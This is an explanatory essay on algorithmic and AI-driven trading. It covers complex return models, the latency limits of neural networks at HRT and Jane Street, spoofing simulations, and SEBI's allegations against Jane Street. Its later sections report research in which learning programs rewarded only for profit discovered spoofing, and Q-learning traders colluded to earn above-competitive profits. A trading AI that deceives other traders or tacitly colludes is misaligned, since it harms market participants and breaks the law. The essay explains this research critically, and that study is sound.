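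Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, mentions at least six papers that challenged the findings. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, makes the most revealing criticism. He accepts that the strategy did well on historical data but argues that it learned almost nothing from them. When there are many more features than months, the forecast is approximately a weighted average of the 12 past returns:

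Forecast = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>r<sub>12</sub>

The model gives a past month more weight if that month's predictors resemble today's. Over such a short period, the most similar months are usually the most recent ones, so the model buys after the market has risen. This is momentum, one of the oldest strategies in finance. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the model bets less then.

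Many respectable methods also produce weighted averages of past outcomes. This model's flaw is that its weights depend only on the predictors, not on the returns. If the market changed so that falls usually followed rises, the model would keep buying after rises. Nagel tested this with artificial data in which returns reversed, and the model built the same momentum strategy and performed poorly.

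Other critics question the design of the test. Daniel Buncic of the Stockholm Business School told Bloomberg that the study makes some obviously wrong design choices (*AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash*, 2025). "The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World", by Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi, examines how errors in the predictors affect models of different complexity (summarized by LeCompte in *Factor Model Complexity Versus Predictive Power*). A model that creates thousands of features from a badly measured predictor transforms the error along with the information, so extra features may add little.

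Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, which is the 12,000 coefficients, from effective complexity, which is how freely the forecasts can respond to the data. Effective complexity is far lower because the model has only 12 observations and a penalty on large coefficients. They also discuss the limits on what any model can learn from a small sample, and present new results on combining many complex models.

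This is a reasonable defence of the general theory, since Nagel's result for 12-month samples does not refute a theorem about large models. It is a weaker defence of the market test, because profits from a model with low effective complexity are poor evidence that complexity produced them.

A later criticism, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), compares the 12,000-feature model with one that has no predictors and forecasts the historical average. The complex model's alpha, the part of its return that the benchmark does not explain, disappears. An average of the past 12 months is a crude momentum signal, so this result fits Nagel's explanation.

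The critics currently have the stronger case about the 12-month test, but it is still unclear whether complex models can predict returns in general. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns. It cites a finding by Shen and Xiu that when signals are this weak, ridge regression with many predictors beats a forecast of zero only if it heavily penalizes large coefficients. Firms that train neural networks on order books have far more observations than 12 monthly returns, so a complex model has a better chance of learning something from that data.

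### When a simple rule and a loan are enough

Over a few calm years, a fund that borrows to enlarge a familiar bet can report the same returns as one that has found a better forecast. If investors put money into funds with high recent returns, both will grow. Competition for slow opportunities can therefore favour a simple rule with more leverage, as long as the old signal still works a little, lenders are willing to lend and nobody has to sell in a hurry. Quantitative share trading seems to have been in roughly this state before August 2007.

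Research pays better when it finds signals that rivals do not share, because those raise the ratio of profit to risk and are less exposed to other funds' forced sales. But the fund must also tell a good signal from a lucky one. A strategy with an annual information ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of results before its average profit is two standard errors above zero, while one with a ratio of 4 needs three months. Competition can eliminate bad forecasts quickly when a fund makes thousands of nearly independent bets a day, as Medallion appears to, but a bad model that makes one bet a month on the whole market can survive on luck for much of its inventor's career.

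## Large models and the trade-off between accuracy and delay

A firm that trains a neural network on order-book data has far more to learn from than a fund with 12 monthly returns, but much less time to act on each prediction. A larger network usually predicts better but takes longer to run, and the price can move in the meantime. Trading firms therefore look for the most accurate model they can run within each time limit.

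Blockworks reports that Marc Khoury, a researcher at the market maker Hudson River Trading (HRT), calls the best available compromises between speed and accuracy a "Pareto frontier". A model is on the frontier if no other model is both faster and more accurate. A firm has no reason to keep any other model, but it can use many models on the frontier, from the fastest and least accurate to the slowest and most accurate.

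### How much delay a better forecast can afford

Suppose a price is about to move, and half of the remaining move takes place in each period of length H. A trader who would gain G by acting at once, but acts after a delay of d, gains:

G · 2<sup>−d/H</sup>

The table applies this formula to three invented models.

| Model | Gain with no delay | Delay | Gain if H is 100 microseconds | Gain if H is 10 milliseconds | Gain if H is 10 seconds |
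|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 5 microseconds | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 millisecond | 0.002 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| Large | 4 | 100 milliseconds | 0 | 0.004 | 3.97 |

The large model's forecasts are four times as valuable as the small model's, but they are worthless if the price finishes moving before they are ready. The large model is therefore best for slow price moves and the small model for fast ones.

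A slower model earns more than a faster rival only if the ratio of its undelayed gain to the rival's is greater than 2<sup>x/H</sup>, where x is the extra delay. A model with twice the undelayed gain therefore keeps its advantage until the extra delay reaches H, while one with a 10% larger gain loses it at about 14% of H. This applies to price moves that several traders can profit from. In a race for a single outdated quote, a trader who arrives slightly late usually gets nothing.

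Khoury said in Blockworks that large models are "good at predicting one minute out, but not fast enough to monetize it". Blockworks takes this to mean that the models need most of a minute to process their data. But it also suggests that an advanced model might be a million times slower than a 100-nanosecond strategy, in which case it would take only a tenth of a second. A delay that short would spoil a one-minute forecast only if much of the predicted move came almost immediately, which could happen if rivals had similar forecasts and traded on them at once.

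### How Jane Street combines fast and slow models

In *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, Ron Minsky says that 10 nanoseconds is a significant part of the time budget for some of the firm's systems. Other decisions wait for a person to think. According to In Young Cho, who leads much of the firm's machine-learning research, researchers used to concentrate on the model and assume that someone would find a way to run it. For some models, they now start with the hardware's limits and look for the best model that fits within them.

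Minsky described the range of systems in more detail in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The table is based on a written summary of the interview, *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*. GPUs are chips that carry out many calculations in parallel.

| Time available | Hardware | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 nanoseconds | FPGAs connected directly to the network fibre | Very simple |
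| Microseconds to milliseconds | General processors, FPGAs and GPUs | More complex as the time increases |
| Hours to days | Can be in a distant data centre | Large and complex |

The firm combines these systems in one strategy. Many of its models estimate what an asset is worth, and other programs can use those estimates. For example, a market-making program might raise its bid and ask because a slow model values the share more highly, while an FPGA would cancel the bid if index futures suddenly fell.

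The time a system takes to decide is separate from how far ahead it predicts. HRT now holds some positions for days and can use its shorter-term models to choose when to buy, according to *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025), Spoken Goods' summary of an interview with Iain Dunning, the firm's head of AI research. If HRT expects a share to rise over the next three days, a one-second delay hardly affects that forecast, but it may affect the price HRT pays for the share.

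### From hand-made signals to raw data

Jane Street's early models were often linear regressions. Like Automated Trading Desk's first model, a regression is a weighted sum of signals a researcher chose, but its weights are estimated from data, while Automated Trading Desk's were informed guesses. Minsky was fitting statistical models in his first job at Jane Street, around 2003. But he recalls in Signals and Threads' *The Uncertain Art of Accelerating ML Models* (2024) that the firm was hardly using neural networks when Google was already designing chips for them. In March 2025 he said that the firm's new models were producing a significant amount of its profit.

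HRT made a similar change. Its researchers used to design signals by hand and feed them into simple models. Now they train large networks to find patterns in the raw record of quotes and trades. Spoken Goods reports that this record is by far the most useful data for predictions over minutes or hours. News and company filings become more useful for predictions over several days.

Large networks need a lot of data. Khoury's *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, puts HRT's data at the equivalent of trillions of tokens. Tokens are the units of text from which language models learn, but in HRT's case each token is a market event. *HRT Trains AI Models on Trading Data* puts the total at more than 100 terabytes, covering over two decades of trading in shares, futures and cryptocurrencies.

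Other figures from HRT are hard to reconcile with that. Khoury's abstract mentions terabytes of market data every day, while Dunning, in *Scaling Deep Learning in Financial Markets* (2026), says the models process petabytes a day. One petabyte is ten times the 100 terabytes that supposedly cover two decades. The firm may be counting different things, such as compressed and uncompressed data or repeated passes over the same records. The figures are good evidence that HRT handles a very large amount of data, but not of how fast that amount is growing.

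Most of this data is also noise. Cho repeats a colleague's comparison to training a language model on 100 times as much data, of which 99 parts are garbage, without knowing which part is useful. Competition makes the problem worse because traders who notice a pattern trade on it until it disappears, which is why Minsky calls markets "anti-inductive". A network trained on last year's market may have learned patterns that have since disappeared, whereas the task of recognising handwritten digits barely changes over decades. Jane Street therefore uses some of its spare computing power to retrain its models.

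Even a successful network may predict only slightly better than chance. The summary of Dunning's interview gives 50.1% as an example of useful accuracy. At that accuracy, a trader who bets $1 at a time gains 0.2 cents a bet on average, and needs a million independent bets to reach a profit-to-risk ratio of 2, compared with 10,000 at 51%. Trading costs of 0.2 cents a bet would eliminate the profit. Such a small edge is useful mainly to a firm that already trades cheaply and in very high volume.

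### What firms lose by giving up simple models

Jane Street still uses simple models where data are scarce. With only a few examples, a linear regression is less likely than a large network to fit noise, and researchers can draw on what they know from other markets.

A simple model is also easier to correct by hand. Cho gives the example of the pandemic, when a researcher who understood why a regression worked might have been able to estimate how its weights should change, even though the data contained no earlier pandemic. Nobody can do that by inspecting millions of weights in a neural network. In his interview with Patel, Minsky said that human traders remain especially useful during sudden changes in the market. Days with such changes are often the most profitable for firms that supply liquidity. A network that adapts to many small changes through retraining can still adapt badly to a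 rare event.

Researchers cannot easily judge a large network by its reasoning, so they have to judge it by its predictions on data it has not seen. Cho warns that this test becomes less reliable when many people at a firm try similar ideas on the same data. If 20 researchers each test a useless idea that has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If the firm sees only the successful test, it may use a worthless model.

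It is also unclear how much trading these networks control. The summary of Dunning's interview describes Hudson River Trading's strategy as "entirely driven" by large models. In a job advertisement, *AI Research Engineer, Inference*, the firm claims only that its most powerful models drive "a significant fraction of our trading". The advertisement is probably more reliable because it is in the firm's own words, though it gives no percentage.

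HRT and Jane Street give these talks and interviews partly to recruit researchers, so they have a reason to make the work sound advanced. Khoury's abstract calls HRT's models the most predictive in the world, but outsiders cannot check this because rival firms keep their models secret. The firms have less reason to exaggerate the limits they describe, such as short deadlines, noisy data and accuracy barely above 50%.

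### How quickly a neural network can answer

Public hardware tests give a better idea of which models are fast enough. The best-known benchmark comes from the Strategic Technology Analysis Center (STAC), which audits tests of financial technology. The benchmark uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports audited results for three model sizes. The smallest model gave 99% of its answers within 4.7 microseconds, the middle one within 7.1, and the largest, about 200 times the size of the smallest, within 15.8.

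NVIDIA also ran its own tests on a less power-hungry GPU, which suits the cramped computer rooms beside exchanges.

| Network | Weights | Average time, microseconds | 99% of answers within, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (communication with the GPU only) | 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Small | 160,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Medium | 635,000 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Large | 16.7 million | 13.2 | 14.2 |

The large network has about 100 times as many weights as the small one but takes less than four times as long to run, because most of the extra calculation happens in parallel. The small network fits on one of the GPU's 186 processing units, while the large one uses 184 at once. Those units have to exchange results, which adds some delay, and the GPU has no room to run a second large network.

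In the audited results, the largest network takes about 11 microseconds longer than the smallest. If half of the remaining price move happens every 100 microseconds, the formula above implies that the large network needs to be only 8% better to make up for the delay. If half happens every 10 microseconds, it needs to be more than twice as good.

NVIDIA achieved these times partly by doing most of the computation before the timer started. The small network reads a window of 64 time steps, and each step takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or about 160,000. The whole window takes about 10 million multiplications, but the GPU can process all but the last step before the new data arrives. NVIDIA says that recent FPGA entries used the same approach.

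The program also stays on the GPU permanently, with its weights loaded. Sylvain Gugger, an engineer at Jane Street, says on Signals and Threads that starting a new program on a GPU can take a few microseconds and sometimes up to a millisecond. Any such delay would last longer than many of the calculations in the table.

FPGAs can be faster still. According to a comment on NVIDIA's developer forum, STAC published an audited result in late April 2026 in which an FPGA ran the smallest benchmark network in under 2 microseconds. That is less than half the GPU's time, but more than 40 times as long as the fastest machines on Eurex take to respond.

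These results cover only part of the time a trade takes. In NVIDIA's test, the timer starts when the input is already in the computer's memory and stops when the network produces a number. A trading system also has to read the exchange's message, check the proposed trade and send an order. The benchmark doesn't measure forecast accuracy either, so a network with random weights would score as well as a trained one.

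A model can also fall behind when several events arrive close together. In an older analysis, NVIDIA counted how often the gap between two trades was shorter than a network's response time. This happened 0.14% of the time for the smallest benchmark network, 0.58% for the middle one and 8.52% for the largest, which then responded in under a millisecond. Today's shorter response times should reduce these figures. But market events come in bursts, as Hudson River Trading's *Machine Learning at HRT* notes, so an average can hide the worst cases. A queue is most likely when the market is busiest, which is also when a late answer may cost the most.

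In trading data from Eurex, reactions of one to ten microseconds had the best signal-to-noise ratio, which is consistent with firms running small networks at that speed. Many of those reactions took between 4.4 and 4.8 microseconds, close to NVIDIA's result for its smallest network. The match is probably a coincidence, since the Eurex times include work that NVIDIA left out. Ordinary software with a simple rule could also have produced those times.

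### Bringing a large model's forecast to a fast decision

A large network that is too slow to respond to an event can still set the threshold for a fast rule in advance. Firms can also train a small network to imitate a large one, a method called distillation.

Researchers run the large network on historical data and record its forecasts. They then train the small network to reproduce those forecasts instead of the price changes that followed.

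Training a small network to copy a large one's estimates, called distillation, can be easier than training it on prices directly. Suppose a certain pattern in the order book raises the price by 0.1 ticks on average, but individual moves range from five ticks down to five ticks up. A network trained on the actual moves needs a huge number of examples to average out the noise. If the large network has estimated the effect at 0.1 ticks, the small one can learn that number from far fewer examples. However, the small network will also copy the large one's mistakes, and it may be too small to reproduce some patterns at all. Distillation is common in machine learning, but it is hard to tell from outside how much trading firms depend on it.

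Firms can also buy or build faster hardware. Odd Lots' *Inside Hudson River Trading's Blistering Token Burn*, a 2026 interview with Dunning, covers why HRT might develop its own chips. Ordinary AI services use their chips more efficiently by grouping requests from many users. HRT can do less of this because market events keep arriving and a forecast loses value while it is held back to be grouped with others. A chip that is efficient for a chatbot may therefore suit a trading system poorly.

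Dunning's account fits this. In his view, firms have largely finished reducing transmission delays and now gain an advantage by making the smartest decision within a given response time. Speed still limits every decision, but two firms with the same delay can compete on the quality of their forecasts.

Safety checks also take up some of the available time. No neural network at HRT sends orders directly to an exchange. The network proposes what to do, and separate programs, which people have checked carefully, decide whether the orders are safe to send. Dunning described this as a precaution against disasters like Knight Capital's. A firm could remove the checks, as Automated Trading Desk once did, but it would risk a very large loss for a small gain in speed.

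### Why most of the computing goes into research

Trading firms seem to use much of their computing power before they make any trades. In Optiver's *Accelerated computing in trading, powered by NVIDIA*, NVIDIA's Ioana Boier says much of the accelerated computing in capital markets still goes into research, and live forecasting is not the main use.

Jane Street's spending is consistent with that. In a March 2025 interview, Cho said the firm had high-end GPUs in the "mid thousands". One Texas data centre now has 4,032 of them, according to Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*. The firm claims to have tens of thousands in an advertisement on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Minsky said the firm "didn't know what a GPU was" five years before Cho's interview.

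Faster experiments are valuable because, as Minsky also said, most research ideas are bad. Cho estimates that a study that took her a week ten years ago would now take ten minutes. If one idea in 100 works, a researcher running one test a week would find a good idea about every two years. At ten minutes a test, 100 tests would take about 17 hours. In practice, thinking of 100 ideas worth testing would take much longer than testing them. Rapid testing also produces more bad ideas that pass by luck, so a firm needs good checks as well as fast computers.

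Gugger says he has sometimes made a model train four times faster by changing about five lines of code. The same research budget then pays for four times as many experiments, though the finished model runs no faster in the market.

Jane Street is willing to accept less reliable computers for research. According to the summary of Patel's interview, the firm may leave some GPU clusters without backup generators, because waiting for generators could delay the clusters by six months. Power cuts are less harmful during training, where they waste time, than in live trading, where they could leave the firm with positions it cannot control.

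Research is also limited by electricity and skilled people, not just computers. HRT's main long-term difficulty is getting enough affordable electricity, according to the summary of Dunning's interview. Jane Street is always short of computing power too, but it regards finding and training good people as the harder problem.

### Can general language models trade?

The networks that HRT and Jane Street train on market data differ from general language models, which learn mainly from text. Trading firms also use language models, often to read documents for other systems. Jane Street, for example, uses them to extract information from text. Jump Trading's *Domain-Adapted Agents for Quantitative Research at Scale* describes adapting language models to produce live trading signals from text. The firm also combines written sources into forecasts for human traders and automated strategies.

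Blockworks claims that general models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not good enough to turn years of market data into a two-minute price forecast, but it does not report a test. A fair test would be difficult because a language model may have been trained on the outcomes. If its training data include news from 2024, a simulation of trading in that year partly tests recall, and the model could appear to predict a crash that the news had covered. Dunning raised this problem in his Odd Lots interview.

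A live contest avoids that problem, but a short one mostly measures luck. Suppose six language models with no skill trade volatile assets for three weeks, and each model's return over that time has a standard deviation of 20%. If their results are independent, the worst of the six will lose about 25% on average and the best will gain about as much, so a spectator could easily mistake the winner for a skilled trader.

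Suppose one of the six is skilled, with an annual information ratio of 2, which would be excellent for most funds. Over three weeks, its expected profit would be only about half a standard deviation. It would win the contest about 29% of the time, compared with 17% if it had no skill. It would need about a year of trading for its expected profit to reach two standard errors above zero.

Thousands of trades in those three weeks might not solve the problem. A model that makes 1,000 trades that all depend on Bitcoin rising has made something close to one large bet. A better contest would run each model many times, in different markets and over different periods, and compare it with a simple rule that took the same amount of risk. Developers may release a new model before such a contest has run long enough, and the old model's result would then be weak evidence of how its successor would perform.

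## Anticipating, misleading and colluding with other traders

A good price forecast is worth less if other traders can tell that someone is acting on it. If the forecast is for a rise, they will buy first and push the price up before the forecaster has finished buying. A trader can therefore profit from modelling other traders as well as prices, to work out their plans and to hide or disguise his or her own.

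### The cost of being noticed

Suppose a fund wants 100,000 shares, and sellers offer 1,000 shares at $50.00 and another 1,000 at each cent above that. A single order for the whole amount would go through 100 price levels and cost $49,500 more than buying everything at $50.00. The fund can instead send 100 orders of 1,000 shares and wait for new sellers to arrive after each one. If each order raises the price by only a tenth of a cent, the extra cost falls to $4,950.

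Suppose another trader recognises the pattern after 20 orders and starts buying too, which raises the price by 5 cents for the rest of the fund's purchases. The fund pays another $4,000 on its remaining 80,000 shares, so its trading costs go up by about 80%. If the other trader had needed 60 orders to recognise the pattern, the fund would have paid only $2,000 more.

The fund can make detection harder by varying the size and timing of its orders, and the disguise doesn't have to be perfect. Say the rival makes $600 when there really is a large buyer and loses $400 when it has mistaken ordinary trades for one. If it is right with probability p, its average profit is:

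600p − 400(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 40%, so the rival will give up if the fund can make it wrong more than 60% of the time. But hiding the order takes time, during which the price may move, and a fund whose forecast is good for only an hour cannot spread its order over a day.

Early high-frequency traders watched the quotes of Nasdaq's market makers for signs of large orders. *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2021) tested a similar kind of inference by training a neural network to identify which of four types of trader had placed each order in a simulated market. The network did relatively well compared with simpler methods. The task is harder on a real exchange, where orders are anonymous, so an observer cannot easily follow one trader's orders over time or check whether a guess was right.

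### How false orders mislead a program that learns

Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel so that demand or supply looks larger than it is. This puts false information into the order book, whereas splitting an order withholds information from it. Regulators treat spoofing as illegal.

Spoofing works only on traders who use the book, such as GD, the tournament algorithm that estimates how likely other traders are to accept each price. Its generalised form is called heuristic belief learning (HBL). When an HBL buyer considers a bid, it counts the evidence in recent orders that such a bid would succeed, E, and the evidence that it would fail, F. Bids that traded at the same price or lower are evidence of success, and so are offers to sell at that price or lower. Unfilled bids at the same price or higher are evidence of failure. The estimated chance of success is:

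E/(E + F)

Suppose the asset is worth 110 to the buyer, who has counted 8 pieces of evidence that a bid of 99 would succeed and 2 that it would fail. The buyer estimates an 80% chance of success. A spoofer then adds false bids at 99, which the buyer counts as 30 more failures, and the estimate drops to 8/40, or 20%.

| | Bid of 99 | Bid of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the bid succeeds | 11 | 8 |
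| Estimated chance before the false orders | 80% | 95% |
| Expected profit before | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Estimated chance after the false orders | 20% | 95% |
| Expected profit after | 2.2 | 7.6 |

The buyer raises its bid from 99 to 102, although its valuation of the asset hasn't changed. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) stresses that HBL's estimate is unrelated to an asset's true value. A trader can therefore value an asset correctly and still overpay because it misjudges the competition.

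### Who loses from spoofing

Wang, Hoang and colleagues, including the University of Michigan computer scientist Michael Wellman, studied this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2021), using a simulated market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some of the traders used HBL, and others used versions of zero intelligence (ZI), which ignore other traders' past orders. Despite their name, these ZI traders update an estimate of the asset's value from their own noisy information.

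The researchers ran thousands of simulations with different mixtures of 11 strategies and looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching strategies. They repeated this in nine environments that differed in how much the asset's value moved and how accurately each trader could observe it. Without a spoofer, most equilibria included HBL traders. Markets with HBL traders usually had larger total gains from trade and prices closer to the asset's value.

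Wang and colleagues then added a spoofer that kept a large false buy order just below the best bid. In the smaller markets, the HBL traders, who paid attention to other traders, lost 184 as a group on average, about 1% of all gains from trade. The ZI traders, who ignored other traders, gained 19. In the larger markets, the HBL traders lost 238 and the ZI traders gained 40.

The manipulator itself gained little from spoofing. In a separate test, it bought one unit and later sold it at a higher price. In the smaller markets, this earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it. A manipulator that could trade more units might have earned more.

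When the researchers let the ordinary traders change strategy in response, fewer of them learned from the order book. The table shows three of the environments with 65 traders. Where there are two figures, the researchers found two equilibria.

| Movements in value | Traders' own information | Share using HBL without spoofing | Share using HBL with spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74% or 80% |
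| Medium | Moderate | 56% | 52% |
| Large | Good | 37% | 0% or 29% |

Traders with poor information of their own mostly kept using the order book, because an occasionally false source was still better than none. Those with good information could do without it, but the market worked less well if they all ignored it. In the last row, total gains from trade were 1.5% lower than without spoofing when 29% of traders still used HBL, and 7% lower when nobody did.

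Traders can also learn from the book more carefully. In one variation, HBL traders ignored orders at a chosen price level where false orders were likely. This cost them little as long as they still used the best bid and ask. In another, they added a random offset to each price they calculated, which can correct a bias in their estimates. These traders generally earned more than standard HBL traders, with or without a spoofer in the market.

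An exchange can reduce spoofing by hiding part of the order book. The manipulator always chose to spoof when the exchange showed the whole book. Once the exchange hid the best price on each side, the manipulator stopped spoofing entirely in the calmest of three environments and in three of four equilibria in the middle one. Hiding more levels made the book less useful to honest traders as well.

The simulations probably make spoofing look easier than it is, because their spoofer reacted infinitely fast and so its false order could never trade by accident. A real spoofer needs to be fast as well as right about its victims. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful, in more liquid markets. Spoofing does happen in real markets, though. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of account records from the Korea Exchange, which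 found that investors tried to make the order book look unbalanced by placing orders that had little chance of trading.

### Learning to manipulate from profit alone

In these simulations, people wrote the spoofing strategy. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) examined whether a program rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing on its own.

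The simulated market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who compared the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. A hand-written spoofing program made money and left the fast traders worse off. Larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. When a learning program replaced the hand-written one, it learned to spoof without being told to. A second program, trained to recognise spoofing, was then used to steer the learner away from it.

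The discovery is less surprising because the researchers had first made sure that spoofing was possible and profitable in the simulated market. With enough attempts, a program that searches for profit should find a profitable strategy if the strategy is simple enough. But the result shows that a developer can produce a spoofer without writing any code intended to deceive.

*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) argues more generally that learning algorithms can manipulate a market unintentionally. In its model, manipulation arises only when individually ordinary actions occur in a particular order. For example, a market maker that owns too much of a share posts an offer to sell and a larger bid to buy, as market makers often do. Other traders see the large bid, expect the price to rise and accept the offer, and the market maker then cancels the bid. If the sequence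 makes money, a learning algorithm will repeat it.

Cartea and colleagues conclude that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to this kind of learning. That is evidence that algorithms could learn to manipulate the book there, but not that any have. It would be difficult to find out, because investigators have to show why a trader cancelled its orders to prove spoofing, and cancellations are routine. Traders cancel 95% of the limit orders on Nasdaq, according to one study that Wang and colleagues cite. A program that repeats whatever has been profitable may also have no intention for investigators to find.

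### Holding back to earn more

Traders who all know the same thing can reduce each other's profits by trading on it too heavily. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price. Each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

| | Units each buys | Total price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
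| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| Only one holds back | 3 and 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

Two informed traders each earn more if both trade less aggressively on what they know, but the price then reflects less of their information. They face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the speed race, because in a single round each does better by competing.

Speculators who trade repeatedly can punish cheating. Suppose the two speculators each buy 3 units, but switch to 4 units for the next two rounds whenever the price rises by more than 7. A speculator who cheats by buying 4.5 units gains 2.25 once, then loses 2 in each of those two rounds, so cheating leaves the speculator worse off. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if cheating shows up in the price. If other people's orders often move the price by 5 in either direction, the speculators can't tell the rise of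 6 caused by honest buying from the rise of 7.5 caused by cheating.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied whether learning algorithms would reach such an arrangement without instructions in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They extended the economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. A few informed speculators trade a new short-lived asset each period, alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores short-term news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets a price to keep both its pricing errors and its stock of the asset small.

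Each speculator is a Q-learning algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each order size has been in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's value in the last period and its value now. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

New estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + ρ · best estimate for the next situation)

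The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest result counts, and ρ determines how much future profits count. The algorithm mostly chooses the order size with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. It explores less often as training continues. It has no information about who its opponents are and cannot communicate with them.

Across a wide range of conditions, Dou and colleagues found that these algorithms settled on smaller orders and earned more than they would in competition. This made markets less competitive and prices less efficient. The algorithms reached this outcome in two very different ways, depending on how much the price revealed.

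### Collusion by retaliation and collusion by mistake

Retaliation developed when there were few noise trades and many investors who ignored the news. At first the algorithms traded aggressively, because large orders had done well against opponents choosing at random. Once they all traded aggressively, those profits fell. When the algorithms occasionally experimented, small orders earned more after a moderate price move, so they began using small orders in those periods. Small orders produced another moderate move, so the pattern continued. After a large move, aggressive orders still earned more, and all the algorithms went back to them for a while.

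Together, these habits work like a price-trigger strategy, and Dou and colleagues describe the result as collusion through "artificial intelligence". But each algorithm has only learned which orders are profitable after which prices.

When the price revealed too little for this to work, the algorithms often still ended up with small orders because of an error in how they learned. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". The earlier example shows how it can happen. While the rival buys 3 units, an order for 4.5 earns 20.25 on average and an order for 3 earns 18. If noise traders push the price up or down by 3, the large order earns either 6.75 or 33.75, and the small one earns 9 or 27.

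A run of bad luck might lower the algorithm's estimate for the large order to 15, so the algorithm switches to the small one. If it has almost stopped exploring by then, it never tries the large order again and so never corrects the estimate. If good luck instead raises the estimate to 26, the algorithm keeps placing large orders, and later results bring the estimate back towards 20. The small order has unlucky runs too, but its results vary less, so its estimate is less likely to fall below 15.

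If both algorithms make this mistake, both buy 3 units and earn 18, the same as they would in a cartel. Neither monitors the other, and neither would retaliate if the other bought more. This kind of collusion requires no understanding of strategy, so high joint profits are poor evidence that the traders are modelling each other.

The difference matters for how long the profits would last. A new competitor could exploit algorithms that had made the mistake by placing large orders, and a firm's own researchers could find the mistake by testing larger orders. Competition should therefore remove the mistake unless firms use similar learning methods and rarely test them. Collusion by retaliation should be harder to undercut, because the algorithms respond to a newcomer's large orders by trading aggressively.

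Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about language and law, especially for collusion by mistake, but it does not affect the finding that the algorithms earned profits above the competitive level. The researchers define collusion by its results, and acknowledge that existing antitrust enforcement, which looks for communication or shared intent, doesn't cover it.

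A bigger reservation is that the simulation may not closely resemble a real market. Yang (2025) explained at a workshop that the study concerns how the algorithms behave once their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change too quickly for learning to stabilise, because rivals revise their programs and signals stop working. Q-learning tables are also far simpler than the networks that trading firms now train. The study supports the claim that algorithms can collude without being instructed to, as others have found for retail pricing algorithms, but it does not estimate how often this happens on exchanges.

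### The Jane Street case in India

In the best-known recent dispute about trading strategy, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street on 3 July 2025 of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, to profit from options on it. SEBI set out its allegations in an interim order, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Jane Street denies manipulation, and no tribunal has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

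The alleged strategy depends on the options market being much larger than the market for the underlying shares. On 17 January 2024, when a set of weekly options expired, trading in Bank Nifty options was worth 353 times as much as trading in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to the index. A trader who moved share prices could therefore affect the value of much larger positions in options.

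SEBI says Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and related futures that morning, which supported the index. At the same time, it built options positions that would gain if the index fell, equivalent to ₹321 billion of shares, 7.3 times as much. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, which SEBI says pushed the index down. At those sizes, a 1% fall in the index would cost about ₹0.4 billion on the shares and futures but earn roughly ₹3.2 billion on the options. Jane Street made ₹7.3 billion on Bank Nifty options that day.

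An arbitrageur can legitimately buy shares while betting against the same index in options. If the options are expensive compared with the shares, the trade profits when the two prices come back together. But the two positions would normally be about the same size, so the ratio of 7.3 is important to SEBI's case. Jane Street also accounted for 15–25% of all trading in most of the bank shares while it was buying.

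Some of SEBI's other evidence is weaker. It added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the last price before it, and calculated that the firm's share purchases had pushed the index up by 49,048 points while everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index itself stood at about 46,000 to 47,000. The method counts every small upward step, even if the price falls back a moment later. If a price alternates between 100 and 101, a buyer who makes 1,000 purchases at 101 appears to have raised it by 1,000. The figures show that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but not how much higher the index was as a result.

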